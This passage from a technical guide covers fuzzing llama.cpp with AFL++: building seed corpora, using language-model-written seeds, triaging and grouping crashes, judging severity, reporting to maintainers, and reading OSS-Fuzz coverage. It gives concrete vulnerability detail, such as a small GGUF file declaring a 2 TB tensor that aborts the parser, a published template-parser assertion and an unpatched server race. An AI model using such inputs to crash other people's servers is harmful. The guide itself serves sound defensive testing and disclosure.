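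After a run, the tester copies AFL++'s queue into the corpus, runs `afl-cmin` again and stores the result with the source code. The next run then starts where the last one stopped, which matters most for automated runs of a few minutes. Inputs that crashed the program belong in the corpus too, once a developer has fixed the defect. AFL++ skips seeds that still crash the target.

Inputs that crashed one copy of a program can also reveal bugs in other copies of the same code. In *Fuzzing BusyBox*, Asmita, Oliinyk and colleagues (2024) tested BusyBox, a single program that bundles more than 300 Linux commands for small devices. They saved 4,540 inputs that had crashed older versions and ran them on the newest one. Ninety-seven still crashed it, in 19 distinct ways according to an automatic sorting tool. Ten hours of new fuzzing found eight distinct crashes, five of which the old inputs had already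 triggered. Developers who ship a copy of llama.cpp's parser can replay its old crash files within seconds.

### Seeds for each entry point

| Entry point | Starting set |
|---|---|
| GGUF loader | One tiny file per architecture and number type, and a 24-byte header that declares no metadata and no tensors |
| Chat request | One minimal request, then one for each optional field |
| Chat template | One template per language feature, plus the templates of popular models |
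| Grammar or JSON Schema | One file per construct, such as a choice, a range, a repetition or a reference |
| Reply parser | Recorded replies from several models, some of them cut off |

For the scheduler, the seeds are the traces of timed requests described in the previous section.

The Python package that comes with llama.cpp can write the GGUF files:

```python
import numpy as np
from gguf import GGUFWriter, GGMLQuantizationType as T
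from gguf.quants import quantize

for arch in ["llama", "qwen2", "gemma2"]:
    for kind in [T.F32, T.F16, T.Q8_0, T.Q4_0]:
        w = GGUFWriter(f"seeds/{arch}-{kind.name}.gguf", arch)
        w.add_block_count(1)
        w.add_embedding_length(32)
        w.add_token_list(["a", "b", "ab", "c"])
        w.add_token_scores([0.0, -1.0, -1.0, -2.0])
        weights = np.zeros((4, 32), dtype=np.float32)
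        w.add_tensor("token_embd.weight", quantize(weights, kind),
                     raw_dtype=kind)
        w.write_header_to_file()
        w.write_kv_data_to_file()
        w.write_tensors_to_file()
        w.close()
```

The script writes 12 files of less than 1 KB each. Types whose names contain a K, such as Q4_K, pack 256 numbers at a time, so they need rows of 256 numbers instead of 32.

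These files suit harnesses that only parse the format and read the weights. A harness that fully loads a model needs seed files that also contain the other settings and tensors the model's architecture requires. The simplest way to make them is to create a one-layer model with random weights in Hugging Face's Transformers library and convert it with llama.cpp's conversion script.

The tester should run `afl-cmin` separately for each harness. The parser reads an architecture name as ordinary text, so the parsing harness needs only a few of the 12 files. The full loading code takes a different path for each architecture, so its harness should keep more of the files.

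If a server's chat endpoint has 30 optional fields, the request corpus starts with 31 files. The 435 possible pairs of fields are too many to write by hand, but a short script can generate them and `afl-cmin` can discard the redundant ones. Each request's prompt should be only one or two words, because with longer text, more of the fuzzer's edits change the prompt instead of a setting.

Template tests have two inputs, the template and the messages. A harness can keep one constant and mutate the other, which requires two corpora, or it can read both from one file with a separator between them. llama.cpp's source code includes example templates and grammars, but some are long, so it helps to add short ones that each use one or two features. For grammars, `root ::= "yes" | "no"` covers choices and `root ::= [0-9]+` covers ranges and repetition.

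Recorded replies should come from every model the program supports, because models differ in how they write tool calls. A few well-chosen cut points provide enough seeds for cut-off replies. In the reply `{"name": "caf\u00e9", "n": 12}`, the tester might cut in the middle of a field name, after the backslash, inside the four-digit code, after the last colon and between the 1 and the 2. The last cut is the most dangerous, because a program that repairs the reply by adding the missing closing brace gets valid JSON with the wrong number and does not crash.

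### Experiments on seed selection

In *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, Rebert, Cha and colleagues (2014) compared six ways of choosing seeds, using 650 processor days. They found 240 bugs in eight applications, and the number of bugs found depended strongly on the selection method. The method used in Peach, a popular fuzzer at the time, may have been no better than picking files at random. However, they fuzzed without coverage feedback, so their fuzzer could not improve on a poor seed the way AFL++ can.

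Herrera and colleagues studied the same question with AFL and AFL++. They collected 2.9 million files in 14 formats and kept about a million after removing duplicates and files above 300 KiB. They ran each combination of program, fuzzer and seed set 30 times for 18 hours, which took more than 33 processor years. Reduced seed sets did better than a single file, a nearly empty seed or the full collection.

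The full collection failed on guetzli, a program that compresses JPEG images, because AFL managed only 0.84 runs a second. Trying each of the 120,000 files once would have taken about 40 hours, and AFL never got as far as mutating one. A large collection can also be less varied than it looks. For the PHP photo code, `afl-cmin` reduced the same 120,000 images to two, because hardly any contained unusual metadata. A collection of thousands of downloaded models with the same architecture would probably shrink similarly.

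Their nearly empty seeds gave mixed results. The table shows the average share of the code that AFL++ covered after 18 hours:

| Program | Input | From a nearly empty seed | From `afl-cmin`'s set |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | JSON | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| re2 | Regular expressions | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| libarchive | Compressed archives | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| libxml2 (Magma) | XML | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| libpng (Magma) | PNG images | 19.1% | 29.6% |
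| poppler | PDF documents | 1.8% | 37.9% |

An empty seed did about as well where the input is short text with simple rules. JSON and grammar parsers in model software take similar input, so starting them from a nearly empty corpus loses little. A GGUF loader is more like a PNG or PDF reader. The JSON result covers only the parser. A chat endpoint also checks for particular field names, which AFL++ has to get from seeds, a dictionary or CmpLog.

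Seeds that led to similar coverage could still differ in how well they exposed bugs. With the one seed that the benchmark's developers had supplied, AFL found a known bug in the JSON library in about five minutes on average. It usually failed to find the bug in 18 hours when it started from the reduced sets. The developers had chosen their seed because it leads to the bug quickly, and a tester looking for unknown bugs can't choose seeds that way.

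The nearly empty seeds led to 41 bugs, 21 of them at least as quickly as any other seed set. One was an endless loop in the TIFF library, caused by a list of image directories that points back to itself. AFL found it in 11 of 30 runs from the nearly empty seed and in at most one run from any other set. Herrera and colleagues suspect that edits to a valid file break its existing list, while AFL can build a faulty list from scratch. They recommend an extra run from an empty seed to find shallow bugs quickly.

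An earlier comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), was even more favourable to the empty seed. On some programs, AFL produced hundreds of crashing inputs from it, far more than from valid files. But one bug can produce that many, so these counts are weaker evidence than Herrera and colleagues' count of bugs. If the format has a header, the seed should contain one. *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (2019) reports very poor results from a file with no content, because AFL could not get past many of the parsers' format checks. For GGUF, the seed can be the 24-byte header in the table of seeds.

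### Seeds written by language models

The most striking gains from model-written seeds come from comparisons with weak alternatives, such as random seeds. Asmita and colleagues asked GPT-4 for scripts in awk, a small text-processing language, and gave them to AFL++ as seeds for BusyBox's awk command. They fuzzed copies of BusyBox from real devices for three hours each, once with these scripts and once with random seeds. Across the 20 copies they list, the random seeds led to 1,199 crashes and GPT-4's scripts led to 3,378, with more crashes from GPT-4's scripts on every copy.

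A tester would not normally start fuzzing an awk interpreter from random bytes, and ordinary scripts from the documentation might have closed much of the gap. The totals are also counts of crashing inputs, not distinct bugs. The researchers examined 15 distinct crashes in the newest version by hand and found nothing readily exploitable. They traced some of the crashes to the C library, including two that closely resembled long-known bugs. The gain was smaller on two other BusyBox commands, `dc` and `man`.

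In *How to Train Your Llama*, Mhiri, Börsig and colleagues (2025) had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 write XML files for AFL during 24-hour runs. They tried the model unchanged, after fine-tuning (which adjusts all its weights), and after prompt-tuning (which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the weights alone). They trained it on 56 malicious and 100 ordinary XML files, and the runs of AFL alone started from the same files.

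| Source of inputs | Paths in libxml2 | Paths in TinyXML-2 | Files the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL alone | 1,698 | 411 | |
| AFL with a grammar-based fuzzer | 4,826 | 1,396 | |
| Unchanged model | 10,705 | 894 | 6,060 |
| Fine-tuned model | 6,719 | 924 | 980 |
| Prompt-tuned model | 11,290 | 5,000 | 13,980 |

Mhiri and colleagues describe the gain as up to six times more code coverage, but this overstates it, because AFL can also queue an input when a loop runs more often. The fine-tuned model needed about 89 seconds per file, compared with 6 for the prompt-tuned one, which helps explain its weaker result. The gain from prompt-tuning was only 5% on libxml2 but more than fivefold on TinyXML-2. They mention no repeated runs, so the 5% could be due to chance. None of the runs found a crash. The comparison between the unchanged model and AFL alone is the useful one for a tester, because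 it suggests that a general model can improve on a small, narrow collection without any training.

A model can also help collect existing files. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) uses one to write search queries, then downloads the files they find. These files did about as well as a hand-built corpus and better than a naive one. This approach suits common formats such as PDF or PNG because many varied examples are already online.

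Models have trouble writing binary formats byte by byte. *SeedSmith* (2026), which targets one suspected defect at a time, has a model write a Python script that builds the file with a standard library. It runs the script, tries the seeds on the program and returns any error messages to the model, for up to ten rounds. If no seed has crashed the program by then, it keeps the seeds from all the rounds as the starting corpus. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method in which the script produces random valid files and AFL-style mutation then alters them.

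This method suits GGUF well. Hardly anyone publishes GGUF files smaller than 1 KB, and a model can extend the script above to more architectures and metadata types. The tester then only has to check that the loader accepts the results.

Without guidance, models tend to write many similar seeds. *AFL-ICP* (2026), which tests industrial control protocols, describes them as repeating the same patterns and missing unusual cases. It queries the model many times to get variety, then filters out invalid seeds. For chat requests, the tester can get variety more directly by asking for one seed per field and one per error message in the source code.

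*FuzzWise* (Nguyen, 2025) uses a second model to predict whether each new seed will add coverage, without running the program. This makes sense where running the program is slow or impossible. If the harness does thousands of runs a second, measuring coverage takes less compute and is more reliable.

A language model that helps generate seeds should finish its work before the fuzzing run starts. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) put models inside AFL++'s mutation loop. With Llama 3.3, about 35% of the requests to the model timed out. After four hours, the combination had covered at most 13.6% of the branches in libxml2, compared with 24.8% for AFL++ alone. It did better than AFL++ alone on a few programs, including the font library FreeType, where it covered up to 40.3% of branches compared with 38.7%. Faster models will narrow the gap, but a script that a model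 writes once can produce thousands of seeds a second without calling the model again.

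## Deciding which failures are defects

After a run, AFL++ leaves the failing inputs in two directories, `crashes` and `hangs`, and its status screen shows the number of files as "saved crashes" and "saved hangs". These counts can be higher than the number of bugs. According to AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, the fuzzer saves a failing input if its execution path includes a transition that no earlier failure had, so a defect that the program can reach in many ways produces many files.

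### Files, stack traces and bugs

The AFL++ documentation says this inflation should taper off quickly, but *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* found otherwise. The paper collected the crashes from many 24-hour runs of AFL and AFLFast on cxxfilt, a tool that decodes C++ function names, and ran every crashing input on 812 versions of cxxfilt built from successive changes to its source code. If a change stopped a group of inputs from crashing, the paper counted that group as one bug. AFL's rule had treated 57,044 inputs as unique, but nearly all of them came from nine bugs.

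One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two. Someone who opened 50 of the files at random would have had about a 1 in 570 chance of seeing the rarer bug.

Grouping by stack trace gives a better estimate. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when the program failed, innermost first. Many tools group two crashes together if their top three to five entries match. When only the top three had to match, the cxxfilt crashes formed 595 groups, or about 66 per bug.

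The method can also hide bugs. Suppose `format` corrupts a string and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. If `f` and `g` both call `format`, comparing the top five stack entries splits this one bug into two groups. Comparing only the top two groups it with bugs in any other function that corrupts a string before calling `prepare`. A tester who opens one file per group then misses the second bug. About 16% of the cxxfilt groups matched more than one bug.

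In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of grouping crashes by bug, using about 327,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. Crashwalk, which compares whole stack traces, produced 1,213 groups, 825 of them for eight bugs in the XML tool xmllint. GPTrace uses a language model to convert traces and sanitizer reports into lists of numbers, then groups crashes whose numbers are close. It produced 75 groups, but some groups in two of the programs mixed different bugs.

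Most of these methods fail on stack exhaustion. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) describes an input to the image library ImageMagick that produced different crash signatures when the same program ran it again. Creating an error record created a list, which created a lock, which requested another error record, and so on until the stack was full. The point where the stack ran out varied, so the top entries of the trace varied too. Such crashes are best grouped by their repeating cycle of functions.

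### From a file to a cause

The sorting procedure has seven steps:

1. Run each file again outside AFL++, with the same build and settings.
2. Shrink the files that still fail.
3. Group them by the top few functions of the stack trace.
4. In each group, find the first operation that went wrong, which may be long before the crash.
5. Work out who can supply such an input to the real program.
6. Fix the cause, then rerun every saved file, including those in other groups.
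7. Add the failing input to the regression tests and the seed corpus.

For the summariser's reply harness, this command covers the first step and a rough version of the third:

```
for f in findings/default/crashes/id*; do
    ASAN_OPTIONS=symbolize=1:handle_abort=1 ./reply_fuzz "$f" 2>&1 |
        grep SUMMARY
done | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
```

The replay prints each distinct error summary with the number of files that produced it. According to ManKier's *afl-fuzz*, AFL++ needs `symbolize=0` while it runs, so the replay has to switch function names back on. Failed assertions all end in the same C library function, so the tester has to group them by the first function in the stack trace that comes from the program's own code.

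If an input file no longer triggers a failure, the settings may differ from those used during fuzzing. AFL's *Interpreting output* gives a different memory limit as the most likely reason. In persistent mode, the failure may instead depend on earlier inputs.

`afl-tmin` also shrinks crashing files, but by default it accepts any smaller file that still crashes, even though the crash may come from a different bug. Setting `AFL_TMIN_EXACT=1` makes it accept only files that follow the same execution path. For GGUF files, it is usually easier to write a tiny valid file and change one field.

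The fourth step matters because the fix should correct the first mistake. When the summariser's parser received `ENDBEGIN`, AFL++'s default settings let the oversized allocation return a null pointer, and the program crashed while copying. With AddressSanitizer's defaults, the same file makes the program fail at the allocation. Both failures come from the subtraction that gave a length of −8. A null check after the allocation would stop the crash, but the program would still search for END in the wrong place.

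A published description can also name the symptom instead of the cause. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2069 llama.cpp* (2026) is titled "infinite recursion" but describes a stack-based buffer overflow. A buffer overflow needs a length check, but infinite recursion needs a check for rules that repeat without consuming any text.

The fifth step often shows that the harness is at fault. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that 44 of 81 sorted crashes came from harnesses that misused the library. In CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), an automated system reduced more than 100,000 crashes to 696 distinct ones and classified 141 as false positives. Software wrote the harnesses in the first project and many of those in the second, so a careful tester writing harnesses by hand may make fewer such errors. A crash counts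 as a defect in the library only if a caller that follows the library's rules can cause it.

The sixth step applies the cxxfilt method on a small scale. If a fix stops failures in three groups, those groups probably came from one bug. Any file that still fails needs its own investigation, even if its trace looks the same.

Developers of the Java library PDFBox added to their own test suite the inputs that one fuzzing project had sent them. A regression test catches only the return of an old defect, but *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which recent code changes had introduced about 77% of some 23,000 bugs. Keeping the input in the fuzzing corpus as well lets AFL++ mutate it when the code around the old defect changes.

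### What each outcome means

The same failure can have very different consequences in a program that handles one task and exits than in a server that many people share.

| Outcome | Command-line tool | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer report | A defect, even if the ordinary build seems to work | More urgent, because the memory may hold other users' data |
| Segmentation fault | One failed run, possibly after memory corruption | Every request in progress fails |
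| Failed assertion | One failed run with an abrupt message | Every request in progress fails |
| Uncaught exception | One failed run with an internal error message | One failed request, or an outage if it stops the engine's main loop |
| Memory exhaustion | The operating system stops the tool | It may stop the server or another program on the machine |
| Timeout | The user cancels the command | One worker is stuck, or all requests wait |
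| Clean error message | Correct behaviour | Correct if the server also answers the next request |

Suppose a server takes 20 seconds to restart and reload a 40 GB model. If one request a minute triggers a failed assertion, the server is unavailable a third of the time and loses all unfinished answers at each crash. If the same assertion fails in a command-line tool, the user only has to retry with a better file.

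A segmentation fault means the program tried to access memory in a way that isn't allowed. An address close to zero usually indicates a null pointer, which is less dangerous than a corrupted one. But Tokarev and Itach saw faults at addresses such as 0x48 that came from a use after free, so the tester should replay the file with AddressSanitizer before treating the fault as harmless.

Memory exhaustion is a defect if the program requests far more memory than the input justifies, and maintainers may disagree about how much that is. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a report that the maintainers of the video library libvpx closed because the format permits frames of 65,536 × 65,536 pixels. One such frame takes 6.4 GB at 1.5 bytes per pixel. A server that accepts video from strangers still needs its own, lower limit.

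By default, AFL++ counts a run as a hang after one second, or after the ordinary time limit if that is longer. A busy machine can make a slow run look like a hang, so the tester should repeat the run on an otherwise idle machine with a limit of perhaps 30 seconds. If the run finishes, the tester can double the length of the input and measure again. A fourfold increase in running time suggests that the algorithm will become unusable on long inputs.

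A true hang can stop a server as effectively as a crash. CERT Polska's system found an integer overflow in ModSecurity, a web traffic filter, that let a single request with an empty parameter block a worker process. The same mistake was in three source files, apparently because the code had been copied.

### The 500-trial GGUF run

*llama.cpp / GGML*, a report on Hugging Face, describes a small mutation run against llama.cpp's GGUF parser. In each of 500 trials, the tester changed one to six random bytes in a valid file of about 13 KB. Most of the malformed files led to aborts with a clear error message, which the tester set aside as intended, leaving two other failures.

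The first was a request for too much memory. The tester reduced the input to a 96-byte file that declared one tensor of 500 billion 32-bit numbers, or 2 TB. The size appears in the log as 1,907,348.63 MB because one MB there is 1,048,576 bytes. The allocation failed, and an assertion then stopped the process with exit code 134 (128 plus 6, the number of the abort signal).

The defect is that the code treats a bad file as a programming error and ends the process, so the calling program can't report the problem and continue. There was no overflow or memory corruption. The tester suggested either adding a configurable limit or returning a null pointer when the allocation fails. The limit is safer, because returning null would still crash any caller that doesn't check for it.

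The second failure came from that mistake in an example program, `llama-gguf`, which used the parser's result without checking whether it was null. The tester found that the real model loader does check, and left this failure out of the main report.

The report rates the memory failure as medium on the grounds that it is on the real loading path. But its demonstration also runs `llama-gguf`. llama.cpp's model loader normally calls the parser with `no_alloc` set to `true`, so it would not request the 2 TB. Giving the file to `llama-server` would show whether the server fails. Until someone does that, the evidence shows a parser defect that affects programs loading weights through the parser, but not a server outage.

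The aborts that the tester set aside can still matter in some settings. Aborting is reasonable in a tool that inspects one file, but a service that loads customers' files should first check each one in a separate process, so that an abort ends only the check.

### An assertion in the template parser

In August 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18581 llama.cpp* (2026) recorded a failed assertion in llama.cpp's chat-template parser. The published input is an unfinished seven-character expression with a number where a filter name belongs, which the parser should reject with a syntax error. According to the record, the project had received an issue report but had not yet responded. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* lists the packages for builds 10108 and 10192 as vulnerable.

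When a template makes a program fail, the severity depends on who supplied the template. Users who write their own stop only their own command. If the template comes with a downloaded model, a server that reads it at startup fails before it has any users. A service that accepts templates from clients, or loads new models while it is running, could lose everyone's requests.

The official ratings do not settle how serious a failure is. Red Hat rates the defect as medium, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) gives it 3.3 out of 10, which is low. OSV gives 7.5 to the assertion in llama.cpp's GGUF field reader, based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability, although a failed assertion normally affects availability and not confidentiality. A tester should therefore judge a failure by its effect on the actual program instead of sorting by score.

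### Failures that come and go

Some inputs cause failures only occasionally. Shirai and colleagues found that irreproducible failures were more common in Go projects and rare in Rust, where the median project could reproduce 98.8% of failures. They also cite earlier work in which developers were less likely to fix bugs they could not reproduce.

An intermittent failure also makes a fix hard to check. Suppose an input fails in one run out of 20. If a change doesn't fix the failure, ten runs in a row will still succeed 60% of the time (0.95^10). It takes 59 successful runs to bring that chance below 5%.

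Threads are a common cause of failures that are hard to reproduce. Tokarev and Itach describe a defect in llama.cpp's server, which can unload the model after a period without requests. A request handler checked that the server was awake, then parsed the request body. If the server unloaded the model during parsing, the handler went on to use the freed vocabulary. If a developer adds a pause between the check and the use in a test build, AddressSanitizer will report the defect almost every time. The handler should keep the model loaded from the check until it finishes.

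ThreadSanitizer helps locate races by reporting unsynchronised access to the same memory, even if the run succeeds. The Linux tool `rr` records a failing run and replays it exactly, so a developer can step backwards from the crash. If the failure disappears when the program runs with one thread, timing is a likely cause.

GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, add two complications. The main program usually continues while a kernel runs, so an error may appear several operations later, with a stack trace that points to the wrong place. On NVIDIA hardware, setting `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` makes the program wait for each kernel. Kernels may also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. PyTorch's `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects repeatable operations where they exist and raises an error where they don't. Trying the input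 on the CPU first can help, since a failure there is much easier to study.

Random sampling is simpler to remove. The tester can make the engine always pick the most likely token, or fix the random seed. If the failure is in the code that reads the answer, it is better to have the stub return the saved reply. For failures that involve several requests, the tester also needs the saved trace and the log-probability comparison described earlier.

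Uninitialised memory can make a program behave differently when it runs the same input again. AFL++'s documentation lists it as one reason for low stability and warns that it may indicate a security bug. MemorySanitizer reports when a program's behaviour depends on memory it never set, but it gives false alarms unless all the libraries are compiled with it.

### Reporting to the maintainers

Many maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. The developer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, in a message that Greg (2026) answered on the oss-security mailing list. A report with an unsorted crash file adds to that work because it leaves all seven steps to someone else.

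Under its early-2026 security policy, for example, llama.cpp asks for private reports with a working demonstration, rejects reports written entirely by AI, and requests at least 90 days for a fix. The policy excludes denial-of-service bugs in the server, which belong in the public issue tracker. It also excludes the `common` directory, which contains the template parser, so a public issue was the right channel for that assertion.

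These rules change. In January, *security* (ngxson, 2026) narrowed what llama.cpp considers a vulnerability. The tester behind the 500-trial run later found the private reporting programme disabled and used Huntr, a bug-bounty service, instead. Rohlf found that the project had stopped issuing advisories for the RPC server until the code improved, and submitted fixes as ordinary public changes.

Serious reports can also go unanswered for a long time. Tokarev and Itach reported an integer overflow in llama.cpp in July 2025, and the project closed the advisory without a fix almost six months later. Several of their other advisories ended the same way. VulnCheck assigned identifiers to their ten findings in May 2026, and five were still unpatched on 1 June, so the two researchers published patches themselves. In *Bug#1125060*, Christian (2026) replied for Debian that a fix for the negative `n_discard`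 value would follow once llama.cpp had one. Until a fix is available, people who run the software may have to switch off the affected feature.

Developers often accept more bug reports when the reports have been carefully sorted first. *FuzzAgent* reported 102 bugs, each with a reproducing input and an explanation of the cause, and developers have acknowledged or fixed 90. Twenty false positives first had to be removed by hand, and six more were dropped after maintainers responded. Three of those six were behaviour that the maintainers considered normal but had not documented.

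A report on the GGUF memory failure could be this short:

```
Problem:   The GGUF parser aborts if a tensor is too large to allocate.
Version:   commit, build options, operating system, installed memory
Steps:     llama-gguf tiny.gguf r        (96-byte file attached)
Result:    GGML_ASSERT(ctx->mem_buffer != NULL) failed, exit code 134
Expected:  an error result, as for other malformed files
Cause:     ggml_init requests the declared size and asserts success.
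Affected:  programs that load weights through the parser
           llama-server: not tested
Fix:       compare the declared size with the file length first
```

The bug report should state how much memory the machine had, because the assertion won't fail on a machine that can satisfy the allocation. The parser will instead find too little data in the file and return an ordinary error, so a maintainer with a larger machine might close a report on a 100 GB tensor as impossible to reproduce.

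## Reading coverage and deciding when to stop

AFL++'s status screen shows how many edges a run has reached but not which lines of code they belong to. The tester has to measure line coverage separately to tell a finished run from a stuck one.

### Measuring coverage

The tester compiles the target again with Clang's source coverage and runs every input in AFL++'s queue through the new build. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026), a guide from a security company, describes a script named `cov-analysis` that does most of this work. For the summariser's reply harness, the commands are:

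```
cov-analysis driver -o driver.c
FLAGS="-fprofile-instr-generate -fcoverage-mapping"
clang $FLAGS -c driver.c -o driver.o
clang++ $FLAGS -DFUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION=1 \
    reply_fuzz.cpp driver.o -o reply_cov
cov-analysis -d findings -e "./reply_cov @@"
```

The coverage build must define the same macro as the fuzzing build. Otherwise, the checks that the tester removed for fuzzing will return and block the inputs. The coverage build normally leaves out sanitizers because they add branches unrelated to the program.

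The result is a copy of the source code with the unexecuted parts marked, plus several percentages. Line coverage can mislead. The first version of the summariser's parser contained this line:

```cpp
if (!start || !end) return nullptr;
```

If every saved reply contains both BEGIN and END, the line counts as covered even though the function never returned there. Branch coverage shows the missing case because it records whether each condition was ever true and ever false. SRLabs considers 70–85% of the relevant lines and 50–70% of the branches normal for a mature campaign. Many of the remaining branches handle rare events, such as a failed memory allocation.

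### llama.cpp's public coverage report

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, runs six harnesses on llama.cpp. Fuzz Introspector compares the functions each harness executed with those it could reach according to an analysis of the source code. Its report of 12 April 2026 gives these figures:

| Harness | Functions within reach | Functions executed | Published coverage |
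|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 17 | 7 | 70.59% |
| Grammar parser | 285 | 19 | 14.39% |
| JSON Schema converter | 675 | 511 | 76.3% |
| Model loader | 1,103 | 56 | 5.53% |
| Model loader, structured input | 1,103 | 56 | 5.53% |
| Inference | 1,521 | 232 | 22.75% |

#### The model loader

The model-loading harness can reach 7,681 call sites (places where one function calls another), and 7,449 of them (97%) lie behind a single fuzz blocker. According to the report, this blocker is at the function that destroys a model object.

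Part of the reason is that neither loading harness executed any code in `gguf.cpp`, which contains the GGUF parser, according to the list of source files. The harnesses apparently create an empty model object, fail some check and delete the object before they parse the file. If so, they have not been testing the code described earlier, with its overflows and missing range checks.

Better inputs are unlikely to help, because the harness with structured input stopped at the same point after the same number of functions. The inference harness did execute code in `gguf.cpp`, so the parser is present and working in that build. The cause is probably a setting or an initialisation step in the two loading harnesses. A tester should run one valid GGUF file through a loading harness in a debugger, find the branch that returns early and correct whatever triggers it. A new coverage report should then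 show executed lines in `gguf.cpp`.

The inference harness has a similar problem at a later stage. The report shows no executed code in the files that set up a model's context and build its computation graph. The largest blocker, which keeps the fuzzer from reaching 5,975 of 8,990 call sites, is in the loading code, before the program reserves memory for the weights. This harness should load a tiny valid model once and fuzz only the prompt.

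Faulty harnesses are common enough that testers should suspect one whenever coverage is very low. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses in 70 projects and submitted 53 fixes, of which 45 had been verified or merged by the end of April. Repairing the harnesses exposed two real bugs in the projects.

#### The JSON Schema converter

The converter's 76.3% coverage mostly reflects other code, so it is less meaningful than it looks. The report lists 375 reachable functions in a bundled JSON library and only 6 in the converter. A fuzzer can raise this percentage for days by finding new ways to break JSON syntax.

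The converter's main routine, `visit`, has a hit count of 0, and Fuzz Introspector recommends it as the target of a new harness. `visit` may still have run, because the analysis follows calls in the source code and can miss a call when a program stores a function in a variable and calls it later. Replaying the corpus in a coverage build would show whether any input reached `visit`.

If none did, the tester should add one small schema per feature and a dictionary with words such as `"properties"` and `"minItems"`. Two other changes are useful even if some did. AFL++ can leave chosen files uninstrumented, so new paths in the JSON library no longer fill the queue. A custom mutator can generate valid JSON directly, so that every run gets past the library and tests the converter.

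The converter did contain at least one more defect. In July, Guittet (2026) recorded for Red Hat a resource-allocation flaw in `transform`, a function in the same source file. Coverage alone would not reveal such a flaw. To catch it, the harness also needs a limit on memory and time.

#### Why the percentages are approximate

The grammar harness shows how much the coverage figure depends on the estimate of which code is reachable. In November 2025, Fuzz Introspector counted 17 executed functions out of 49 reachable ones and reported 69.39% coverage. Its next figures, in January 2026, were 19 out of 275 and 15.27%. The harness had executed two more functions, but its reported coverage fell because the analysis now counted the vocabulary code as reachable.

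The harness's arguments determine whether it can reach that code. The grammar parser needs a vocabulary only when a grammar names a particular token. The April report shows that 15 of the 38 lines in the function that reads such names were executed, so the harness probably passes no vocabulary. Passing a small one would let the harness test the rest of the function.

Fuzz Introspector's percentage can also overstate coverage. The tool takes the number of functions within the harness's reach, subtracts those recorded as missed, and divides the result by the number within reach. For the chat template, this gives (17 − 5) ÷ 17, or 70.59%, but the harness executed only 7 of the 17 functions, or 41%. The remaining five were counted as neither executed nor missed, probably because the coverage build recorded nothing about them. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the tool, plans to identify blockers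 more precisely.

A percentage is therefore useful mainly for comparing a harness with itself, and only while the set of reachable functions stays the same. A list of gaps gives the tester more to act on:

| Gap in llama.cpp's report | Likely reason | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The function that reads model settings ran 87 of its 1,942 lines | Each architecture has its own branch | Add one small seed per architecture |
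| The token-name function ran 15 of 38 lines | The harness passes no vocabulary | Change the harness |
| The function that runs a computation graph on the CPU has a hit count of 0 | No harness gets that far | Write a harness around a valid model |
| The GGUF parser never ran in the loading harnesses | The harness returns early | Repair the harness |
| Code for other operating systems | The build leaves it out | Record the exclusion and move on |

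Some code runs once with a seed and then never again, because every mutation breaks a length or checksum that protects it. The coverage report marks this code as executed, though the fuzzer has hardly tested it. The annotated source shows how often each line ran, and a count of 3 in a queue of 5,000 inputs suggests that the harness needs a structure-aware mutator. A high count doesn't rule out defects either. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's account of a 16-year-old defect in the video library FFmpeg, where fuzzers had executed the faulty code 5 million times without triggering the defect.

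### What a silent run proves

If the harness works, the coverage is good and the fuzzer has found no failures, a tester can estimate how likely the next input is to show something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, and Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018).

The method sorts inputs by what they showed, for example by the path they followed through the program. If *n* is the number of inputs and *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input followed, then

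chance that the next input shows a new path ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

The reason is that if one input is left out of the collection, its path is new relative to the rest only if no other input followed it. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

If a tester has run 100 million inputs and seen 50 paths exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new path is 50 ÷ 100,000,000, or 1 in 2 million. At 4,000 runs a second, the tester can expect a new path in a little over eight minutes, so it is too early to stop. If only one path had been seen once, the expected wait would be about seven hours.

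Böhme uses the estimate as an upper limit on the remaining risk when a campaign has found no errors. An input that triggers an unknown error also produces a new observation, so finding such an error can't be more likely than making a new observation. This limit holds only if the method counts the error as new. A one-byte overflow can follow the same path as thousands of earlier harmless inputs, so the tester has to count each distinct sanitizer report as a separate observation. The estimate doesn't cover errors that no sanitizer or check detects.

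A simpler limit on the failure rate uses only the number of failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successful runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 million runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such inputs is below 1 in 33 million.

Both figures describe inputs made by this fuzzer, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users, who send very different requests, or about an attacker with a better method. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the residual-risk estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

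#### Why AFL++ makes the estimate too low

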